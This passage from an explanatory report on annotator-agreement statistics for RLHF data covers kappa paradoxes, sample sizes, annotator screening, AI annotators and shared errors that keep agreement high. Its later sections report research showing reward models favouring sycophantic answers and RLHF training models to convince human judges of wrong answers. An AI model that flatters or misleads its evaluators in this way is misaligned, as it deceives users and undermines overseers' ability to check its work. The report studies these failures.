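Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Two annotators who are each 85% accurate have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten, assuming they spread their errors evenly over the wrong labels. With a cut-off of 0.667, these annotators would fail on preference pairs and pass on a ten-way list of harms, even though they make mistakes equally often.

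### Why the pattern of disagreement matters

Two datasets can have the same kappa and train very different models. Suppose exactly one response in every preference pair uses bullet points, and the bulleted response is better in 68% of pairs. One annotator always picks the better response, while the other always picks the bulleted one. They agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if the developer randomizes the order of the responses. Two annotators who each err at random on 20% of pairs would have the same kappa.

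With random errors, the better response receives about 80% of the labels on every kind of pair, so a reward model with enough data can still learn which response is better. If the two annotators in the bullet-point example each label half the dataset alone, only 16% of the labels are wrong, but the wrong labels are all on pairs where the bulleted response is worse. Half the labels on those pairs are wrong, so the reward model can't learn which response is better. If the second annotator labels three-quarters of the data, the reward model will learn to prefer the worse response whenever it has bullet points.

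Reidsma and Carletta found the same contrast between random and patterned mistakes in their simulation. Overuse of a label inflated the network's score once kappa fell below a certain point, which depended on how strongly the inputs predicted the true labels. That point was about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong. For moderate and strong relationships, it was at levels that researchers considered tolerable, and for a weak one it could be above 0.8. They concluded that no single threshold could guarantee that data were fit for use.

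The simulation used a single input feature and five labels, so its exact turning points are unlikely to apply to a modern reward model. The mechanism probably still applies, because in *Learning Where It Matters*, errors that depended on response length did far more damage than random errors.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items two annotators disagree on and testing whether their labels are related, which they should not be if the disagreements are random. This test does not work for a two-way choice, because whenever one annotator picks A, the other must have picked B. A developer can instead check whether the disagreements follow some feature of the responses. In the bullet-point example, the second annotator picked the bulleted response in every disagreement. If both annotators had erred at random and at the same rate, each would have picked the bulleted response in about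 half of the disagreements. This check will miss any pattern the developer does not think to look for.

### When one label is rare

Safety data create a different problem, because harmful responses may be a small minority. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses as follows:

| | Annotator 2: safe | Annotator 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Annotator 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

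Observed agreement between the two annotators is 0.92, and each marked 94 of the 100 responses as safe. Chance agreement for kappa is therefore 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, which makes kappa only 0.29. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.29. Gwet's AC1 is 0.91 because its formula gives a chance agreement of 0.113 for these data. With a cut-off of 0.80, the batch passes under AC1 but fails under kappa and alpha.

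In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described a paradox in which annotators can have high agreement but a low kappa. They attributed it to imbalance between the labels, which raises the agreement expected by chance and leaves little room to exceed it. In their second paradox, annotators who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than annotators who use them at similar rates. Suppose two annotators agree on 60 of 100 responses, and the first flags 60 as unsafe. If the second flags 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second flags only 30, kappa is 0.26, although the two now differ much more in how strict they are.

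Gwet's AC1 avoids the first paradox by treating a large majority of "safe" labels as a sign that annotators rarely guessed. This is reasonable for careful annotators working on mostly harmless responses, but it can be badly wrong for careless ones. Suppose two people never read the responses and each click "safe" at random 94% of the time. They will agree on about 89% of responses. Their kappa will be around 0, but their AC1 will be around 0.87, well above the cut-off.

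AC1 also responds very little to agreement on the rare label. If the two annotators in the table had both marked 90 responses as safe and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, they would never have agreed that a response was unsafe, but AC1 would still be 0.89. This is a serious objection to using AC1 when a developer is collecting labels to find unsafe responses.

The low kappa here is informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless. If about 2% of responses are truly unsafe and each annotator independently mislabels 4% of both safe and unsafe responses, the expected counts almost exactly match the table. The annotators may therefore be 96% accurate, in which case their kappa would be 0.85 on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. But unsafe responses are so rare here that false alarms would make up about two-thirds of each annotator's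 flags. AC1 better reflects how careful these annotators are, while kappa better reflects how far a developer can trust their flags.

Scale AI, another data company, advises readers to report kappa alongside a coefficient that resists the paradox, such as the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels and gives 0.84 for the example above. It also suggests testing annotators on a more varied set of items. Adding unsafe responses would raise kappa and show how well annotators can tell safe responses from unsafe ones, but the higher score would not measure how well their flags agree on the original data.

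Feinstein and Cicchetti proposed reporting agreement separately for each label. When either annotator in the table marks a response as safe, the other agrees 96% of the time. For unsafe responses, the figure is only 33%. These two figures don't correct for chance, but the developer can see from them that the batch is weak on unsafe labels, which neither 0.29 nor 0.91 shows.

### How much can a sample show?

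Developers usually measure agreement on a sample, so the score depends partly on which items were sampled. The kappa of 0.44 from 100 preference pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.61, which runs from "fair" to the bottom of "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Quadrupling the sample halves the width of the interval, and narrowing it to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,250 pairs.

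Label Studio advises buyers to pay for a pilot of 200 to 500 pairs before a full purchase. If kappa in the pilot is 0.60 and the labels are balanced, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.71 for 200 pairs and 0.53 to 0.67 for 500. A vendor whose true kappa is right at the cut-off will pass about half the time, whatever the size of the pilot.

Appen advises judging agreement by the lower end of the confidence interval rather than the measured value, so an alpha of 0.82 with a lower end of 0.74 does not meet a threshold of 0.80. This protects the buyer, but a vendor with a small sample needs measured agreement well above the threshold to pass. If the measured kappa is 0.65, the sample must contain about 890 pairs for the lower end to clear 0.60.

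*Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from ATLAS.ti, gives Krippendorff's sample sizes for two annotators using four equally common categories. It takes 81 codings to establish that alpha is at least 0.667, and 139 to establish that it is at least 0.800. Rare labels require far more. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb is that the sample should be large enough for each label to produce at least five agreements by chance. In the safety example, each annotator marks 6% of responses as unsafe, so both would mark the same response unsafe by chance 0.36% of the time. Five such agreements would take about 1,400 responses, and the example has 100.

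With only 100 responses, a couple of judgements can determine the result. The annotators disagreed on eight responses and both flagged two. If each annotator had also flagged one of the responses that only the other flagged, kappa would have been 0.54. If each had instead not flagged a different one of the two that both flagged, kappa would have been −0.05.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of items, but not from the choice of annotators. Another two people from the same annotator pool might have agreed more or less often, and labelling thousands of extra items with the original two would not reduce that uncertainty. Krippendorff cautions that two annotators may not be enough, and that there should be enough to reflect the diversity of the people who will rely on the data.

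### One annotator or a pooled label

Some developers collect several labels for each item and train on the average or the majority, which can be much more reliable than a single label. For averages, the increase follows the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of six has 0.80. A task at the bottom of the acceptable range for single ratings can therefore meet Krippendorff's stricter standard if the developer pays for six ratings per item. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all six annotators share.

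Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers often report the wrong reliability figure. Their example is WordSim-353, in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Researchers use only the average ratings from this dataset, but they usually quote the reliability of one person's ratings. Wong and Paritosh calculated an ICC of 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13. They then had online workers repeat the whole study twice. Single ratings from the two repetitions had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted this improvement using only two ratings per word pair.

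They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rating score describes the labelling process and the pooled score describes the data that people use. A poor process can produce reliable averages if a developer buys enough ratings, and the pooled score alone would not show that the guidelines need work. They leave open whether Landis and Koch's bands should apply to pooled labels at all.

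Standard preference data have one label per pair, so the agreement score for pooled labels in a small test sample would make the training labels look better than they are. Developers who pool preference labels usually take a majority vote, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that converts individual agreement into the reliability of a majority. They suggest measuring that reliability directly by having two separate panels label the same items and calculating agreement between the pooled results. If annotators' errors are independent, developers can calculate the expected agreement in advance. Three annotators who are each 83% accurate will have a correct majority about 92% of the time, and the kappa between two such panels will be about 0.72, compared with 0.44 between two individuals.

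The same arithmetic applies when annotators disagree because of their values. If 70% of an annotator pool prefers the polite refusal to the mild joke about religion, about 94% of 13-person panels will choose the refusal by majority vote. The label is then highly reproducible, even though 30% of the pool prefers the joke.

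## How do AI developers use agreement to accept or reject feedback?

OpenAI's papers from 2019 to 2022 describe using agreement mostly to choose annotators. The company also tried discarding labels it had already collected, but this generally made its reward models less accurate.

### Choosing annotators

In 2019 OpenAI had people supplied by Scale AI pick the best of four texts written by a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a quality check done afterwards, in which an annotator and one of the researchers made the same choice on 44% of items in a sentiment task and 38% in a summary task. Two people guessing at random would match on 25%, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.25 and 0.17.

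OpenAI managed its annotators much more closely in its next project, in which people compared pairs of summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first compared summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. They then gave recruits paid training on a shared set of comparisons, explaining for some of them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept recruits who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep measuring agreement. They showed annotators their disagreements and fired the weakest performers.

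The researchers judged recruits against their own labels, which were not very consistent from one researcher to another. On one set of summaries, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but those labels were no longer independent.

OpenAI tested candidate labellers before hiring them to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on each task. "Sensitive" covered anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, so a candidate could lose marks for finding a mild joke about religion harmless when the researchers did not.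 Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cut-off score of 6 out of 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive text. The researchers made the final choice subjectively and hired about 40 people.

The annotators who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, to see whether people who had not helped train its model would like its outputs. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison doesn't suggest that screening made annotators more consistent with one another. Screening may still have brought the group's judgments closer to the researchers'.

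In a related experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether labels from some annotators could be used to predict the choices of others. They split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. The labels were therefore nearly as useful for predicting the choices of new annotators, provided that OpenAI had chosen those annotators the same way.

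Anthropic did not screen for agreement when it built its 2022 assistant. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. They spot-checked the writing, which was simpler than checking the labels. When they measured agreement later, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with OpenAI's results. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. This error rate is high, but within the range where Gao and colleagues found that random errors do only gradual harm.

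Other developers have used entrance tests. Meta required candidates to agree with its own criteria on at least 80% of answers in one test and 26 of 31 questions in another, according to *Llama 2* (2023). *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, required candidates to label at least nine out of ten pairs of responses correctly, using only pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing this test, while someone who is right on 95% of such pairs has about a 91% chance. The test therefore screens out people who don't read the responses without excluding many people who have unusual opinions.

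### Dropping and relabelling items

Developers can fire an annotator and still keep the labels that person has already given. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the work of annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. They also found that labels annotators had marked as low-confidence were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than removing them.

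They were stricter about the data they used to choose between finished reward models. For each annotator, they estimated how confident a label had to be to match a researcher's choice 80% of the time on average, and excluded labels below that level. This fits the view that evaluation labels need a stricter standard than training labels.

In *CompOrca* (2026), a strict agreement rule removed roughly two good labels for each bad one. The researchers had an AI model judge five times whether each response in a training corpus complied with the request, and compared these judgements with human labels on 450 examples. Keeping only the examples on which all five judgements agreed left 300 and raised agreement with the human labels from 83.3% to 92.0%. These figures imply that the rule removed about 51 labels that conflicted with the human ones and 99 that matched them. The researchers had deliberately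 included 150 disputed examples, so the rule might remove a very different share of the full corpus.

A majority vote among the five passes would not have worked well for the disputed examples either. When only one pass marked a response as non-compliant, the human label matched that pass 55.3% of the time. The human labels were fairly dependable, since a second annotator gave the same label on 96.7% of the 150 examples that were labelled twice.

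A developer can ask more people to label an item instead of dropping it. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice among three annotators matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. If annotators and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, the figure for three would be about 78%, so the improvement was close to what would be expected. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could cover more comparisons with the same number of labels.

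Developers can also drop the question that annotators disagree about. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), experts graded plans for analysing health data against 33 criteria. To make an AI grader more reliable, the researchers removed seven criteria, including some about how a plan handled the distribution of the data when calculating summary statistics. Removing criteria can improve reliability even if nobody becomes better at grading, and the final score no longer covers what they assessed.

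### Accepting or returning a batch

The clearest published example of a batch threshold is *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset from Peking University whose team accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. During the first two weeks, 70 full-time annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. Points of disagreement included whether a factually wrong answer could still be harmless and how an assistant should discuss gun control.

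In response, the team had annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm before anyone ranked it, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Overall, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. This is so close to the 90% threshold that whether a batch passed could easily depend on which items were checked.

Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, tries to find such problems before it orders the full batch. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe the procedure for seven datasets:

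1. Ten professional annotators all label about 50 examples from a dataset.
2. The team collects their questions, gives everyone the same answers and revises the guidelines.
3. Five of the ten annotators independently label each of the dataset's 1,500 examples.

After these steps, Fleiss's kappa still ranged from 0.39 for a two-label task about medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. Four of the seven datasets would fail a cut-off of 0.667. Ant Group published all seven because it held that careful annotators can reasonably disagree about borderline examples. The 52,500 labels cost $4,078, or about eight cents each, so collecting several labels per item can be cheap when the items are short, though comparing two long responses would cost more.

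When Meta compared its Llama 2 chat models with competitors, three annotators rated each comparison on a seven-point scale across about 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models were closely matched. If Meta had rejected evaluations with an AC2 below 0.5, it would have tended to discard the close comparisons and keep those with an obvious winner.

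The table compares these procedures. Its percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks offered different numbers of options and some figures measure agreement with researchers rather than between annotators.

| Source | Task | Measure and value | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four texts | Agreement between annotators and authors: 44% and 38% | Assessed quality after collection |
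| Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | Agreement between annotators: 72%; with researchers on one subset: 77% | Selected, coached and fired annotators |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank several responses | Agreement between annotators: 72.6% | Reported it; screened candidates by agreement with researchers |
| Bai and colleagues | Pick the more helpful or harmless response | Agreement between annotators and researchers: about 63% | Reported it; did not filter annotators |
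| *Llama 2* | Compare two models on a seven-point scale | Gwet's AC2: 0.37–0.55 | Reported it as context for the evaluation |
| *BeaverTails* | Judge the safety of responses | Agreement in quality checks: up to 88–92% | Accepted batches at 90% |
| Ke and colleagues | Seven classification tasks | Fleiss's kappa: 0.39–0.84 | Kept all seven datasets |

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

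Developers often ask annotators to compare two responses instead of rating each one, because they expect comparisons to be more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, each a conversation with two possible responses. Their 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate computer science course, rated each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, they picked the better response and marked whether it was a little or much better. Each item had two annotators, who labelled it in both formats.

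Annotators agreed about as much when they rated responses as when they chose between them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded choices. The researchers also turned the ratings into choices by checking which response had the higher score. Annotators then reached the same result (A, B or neither) on 54% of items, compared with 59% when they chose directly. The weighted kappas were 0.38 and 0.40. These results give little reason to think that choosing is more reliable than rating.

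The two formats often produced different labels, though. An annotator's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. The items that caused the most disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. A developer who drops disputed items would therefore drop mostly different ones depending on the format, even with the same annotators. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so stricter instructions might have produced more overlap.

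Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest filtering out items on which two labels differ by three steps or more, which were about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices. Kappa then rises to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But some of this increase is automatic. Suppose two people rate responses from 1 to 5 at random, so that weighted kappa is 0. Removing every item on which they differ by three steps or more raises kappa to 0.50. Agreement calculated after removing disagreements therefore can't show that the remaining labels are good.

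### How often agreement goes unreported

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate long texts written by a model. Only 46% reported how well the annotators agreed. Some of the others may have used only one annotator, but even among papers that reported having more than one, the figure was only 51%. Tallam's October 2026 article in the Hindustan Times mentions an unnamed analysis whose figures match these.

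About 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Only 6% described filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks. Mei and colleagues counted a paper if it gave any information at all, so these figures probably overstate how much a reader could learn about which labels the researchers rejected and why. They also note that an agreement score is less informative in some studies, such as those where annotators settle every label through discussion.

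The paper's own reporting shows how easily agreement figures get muddled. Its methods section says annotators agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Later, an example paragraph describing the same study gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

Earlier surveys found that an even smaller share of papers reported agreement. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers included an agreement analysis, and *LongEval* (2023) found agreement scores in 12 of 44 papers on summarising long documents. The surveys cover different kinds of papers, so they don't establish that reporting has improved.

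None of these surveys covers system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Meta said it released its AC2 scores partly because there were few public benchmarks for this kind of task. Developers that publish an agreement score may still not report how much data they rejected. Ziegler and colleagues reported only the number of labels they used, and noted that the human effort was somewhat higher because they had thrown away work from annotators who performed poorly. Without knowing how much a developer rejected, a reader can't tell whether high agreement came from good annotation or heavy filtering.

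### Admitting AI annotators

Developers often decide whether an AI model can replace a human annotator by checking whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The AI grader in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* passed this test, matching individual experts on 82.4% of judgements while the experts matched each other on 82.2%. AI annotators did worse in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), where a group of them matched domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human annotators.

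An AI annotator can pass an agreement test by siding with the majority. On the joke pair, where 70% of people prefer the refusal and 30% don't, two people chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time, while an AI that always prefers the refusal will agree with 70% of people. A developer who replaces people with this AI loses the minority's view.

The test also becomes easier to pass if a developer compares the AI with a pooled human label. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts with each other in pairs, but compares the AI with the experts' median rating. Pooling removes some individual mistakes, so an AI that is no better than a person can appear better. For example, the health agent's AI grader matched the majority of experts 86.9% of the time, but matched individual experts 82.4% of the time.

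Developers can compare an AI with human annotators more fairly by leaving out one person at a time, then measuring how well that person and the AI each agree with the others. *HREF* evaluates its AI judges with a leave-one-out agreement rate. Judges based on GPT-4 scored between about 53% and 76%, depending on the version, the method and the type of instruction.

Ant Group uses a much looser standard. Ke and colleagues count an AI's label as correct if it matches at least two of the five human labels. On a two-label task where people split three to two, either answer counts as correct. This avoids penalising an AI for taking a reasonable side on a borderline example, but these examples then can't be used to measure how well the AI labels.

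Developers can also use agreement to check labels that an AI has already given. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, ten people labelled each item in a sample. Their individual labels matched the AI's 88.1% of the time for the original queries but only 72.6% for responses. *BabelSafe* also combined the human labels for responses by majority vote, which can hide disagreement because the majority still confirms an AI label that three people in ten reject.

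The most detailed recent comparison suggests that AI models and people struggle with the same items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used 13 AI models to repeat text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. All three researchers also labelled the texts, using the same written instructions and without discussing them. They then compared each AI model's label with one researcher's label at a time, and checked whether the other two researchers had agreed with each other. In the seven studies where people were more reliable, average agreement between the AI models and the researcher was 0.89 when the other two agreed and 0.66 when they did not. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65.

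The models' agreement of 0.66 is higher than people's by the same measure. Each label had only two options, so when two people disagree, the third must match exactly one of them, and the two average 0.50 agreement with the third. The models did better because they usually chose the label that two of the three people had chosen, much like the AI that always prefers the refusal.

A developer who reports a single average for an AI annotator will miss this pattern. If most of a test set is easy, the AI can pass with a high score while the developer learns little about how it labels the items people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which several AI models disagree. Their labels came from three PhD students who had no practice round and who judged whether a text fitted a category, so the exact figures may not apply to preference pairs.

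## How can annotators agree and still be wrong?

Independent mistakes lower an agreement score, but a shared error, meaning a mistake that several annotators make for the same reason, raises it.

Suppose every preference pair in a dataset has one right answer. On 20% of the pairs, something such as a confident tone misleads every annotator into choosing the wrong response. On the other 80%, each annotator is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree on all of the misleading pairs and on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the others:

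p_o = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.924

With balanced labels, kappa is about 0.85, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale and above Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.80. But each annotator is right on only 76% of pairs (0.8 × 0.95). A developer who assumed their errors were independent would calculate from the same agreement that each was 96% accurate.

The table compares these annotators with others who are also 76% accurate but whose errors really are independent:

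| | Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of 3 | Accuracy of a majority of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76% | 64% | 0.27 | 85% | 98% |
| Shared error on 20% of pairs | 76% | 92% | 0.85 | 79% | 80% |

A cut-off of 0.80 would reject the first dataset and accept the second, even though the first is probably better to train on because its errors are random.

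Dropping the pairs on which two annotators disagree barely helps. It removes 7.6% of the data but none of the misleading pairs, and label accuracy rises from 76% to 78%.

An agreement threshold can remove the best annotator. Suppose one person in the pool ignores tone and is right on 95% of all pairs. She agrees with each colleague on about 73% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.47, while her colleagues have a kappa of 0.85 with each other. A developer who requires a kappa of at least 0.667 would dismiss her and keep everyone else.

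### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 gives mathematical support to the hope that a majority will correct its members' mistakes. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the correct one of two options, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The first row of the table follows this pattern.

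Annotators' judgments may not be statistically independent even if the annotators never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes votes that do not influence one another from votes that are statistically independent. Secret voting can keep voters from influencing one another, but they may still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room. Annotators likewise read the same two responses, follow the same guidelines and often work under the same time pressure.

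Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. For jurors, the latest common cause is usually the evidence they all saw. If a witness lies convincingly, a larger jury will hear the same lie. Annotators' shared evidence is the responses they judge, so a fluent response with an invented statistic can mislead many of them at once.

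If we consider only the pairs with a misleading tone, annotators' remaining mistakes may well be independent. But Condorcet also assumed that each person is right more than half the time, and on those pairs annotators are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem in which accuracy depends on the circumstances. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example they favour the truth on 80% of pairs, so adding annotators cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

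Adding annotators can also lower accuracy. Suppose the tone misleads each annotator only 70% of the time on the misleading pairs. A single annotator is then right on 82% of all pairs, a majority of three on 84%, and a majority of 13 on 81%. Up to a point, the majority corrects random mistakes on the ordinary pairs, but it also outvotes the minority who were not misled by the tone. The revised theorem guarantees steady improvement only if helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, which is not true here.

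### Length, tone and flattery

Length and formatting are the easiest cues to measure. In 2024 the researchers who run Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers, published *Does Style Matter?* They added differences in the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns votes into scores. Length affected votes more than formatting did. Once they adjusted for both, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking. This doesn't prove that voters were wrong to prefer those answers, since a longer answer may be more complete.

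To find out whether a cue causes mistakes, researchers need an independent way to tell which answers are wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested tone this way in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

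Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They marked cautious answers as factually wrong more often than answers written without a tone instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Those answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. The researchers designed the experiment and acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

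The usual quality checks gave little sign of the problem. In a related experiment on ordinary answers, crowdworkers' agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues called this agreement good. A strict developer might have worried about the 0.64, but the score would not have pointed to tone. The annotators were also paying attention. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time.

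Crowdworkers made another shared error with those misplaced answers, marking them as more factually wrong and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on which question the answer was meant for. The researchers suspect that annotators form a general impression first and then let it influence each specific judgement. If so, splitting one judgement into a checklist, as *BeaverTails* did with its 14 harm categories, can raise agreement without making the separate judgements independent.

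A model trained on such feedback may learn an assertive tone along with quality. The correlation between perceived assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68, though this could be partly because better answers deserve more confidence. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a commercial model from Cohere. Hosking and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary evidence because the two models also differed in other ways.

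With flattery, the misleading cue is the user's own opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and found that annotators were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

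In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The misleading pairs in the opening calculation were a fixed 20% of the data, but this result suggests that training can increase their share, because a model rewarded for convincing mistakes will produce more of them.

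These experiments used models several generations old, so their exact figures probably don't apply to current ones. The preference for flattery has persisted, though. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering responses as higher in quality. Many of the cases were personal disputes with no answer key, so these ratings are harder to call wrong than a preference for a false statement. But they show that newer models can still get higher ratings by agreeing with the user.

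If a better model no longer makes obvious errors, its remaining errors are more likely to be ones that most annotators miss. Agreement could then stay high while annotators catch a smaller share of the errors.

### When annotators use the same AI

Annotators who use the same tool can make the same errors, even if the responses they rate contain no misleading cue. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media described Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, then rated and critiqued the responses, checking among other things whether ChatGPT was too sycophantic. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of OpenAI's contractors had been using AI to do their work.

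Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, more than ten thousand people worked on such projects. All three said the rules forbade reviewers from using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Another contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. These accounts show that some reviewers used AI, but not what share of ratings came from it.

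Annotators at other companies described similar habits to *New Scientist*, as HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports. One woman began asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, then found it easier to run everything through one. Strict quality checks may therefore encourage chatbot use, since an annotator who fears rejection has a reason to copy whatever is likely to match other people's labels.

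Employers will struggle to detect AI use from the labels alone. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than trust AI detection software. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so they don't help when a contractor just picks "A" or "B".

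An agreement test is likely to favor annotators who consult the same AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of voting in which each person copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose the opinion leader is a chatbot that is right on 80% of pairs, while annotators working alone are right on 85% and make independent mistakes. Two annotators working alone agree on 74.5% of pairs. If each copies the chatbot on a random half of the pairs, agreement rises to 79%, but each annotator's accuracy falls to 82.5%. A majority vote also loses its ability to correct mistakes, because each annotator is right only 42.5% of the time when the chatbot is wrong. The majority of a large enough panel will therefore repeat nearly all of the chatbot's mistakes.

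Another of Cox's sources, who had worked for various AI companies, sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. An agreement check could easily catch this person, but it would favour annotators who all copied the same chatbot.

### What AI suggestions do to labels

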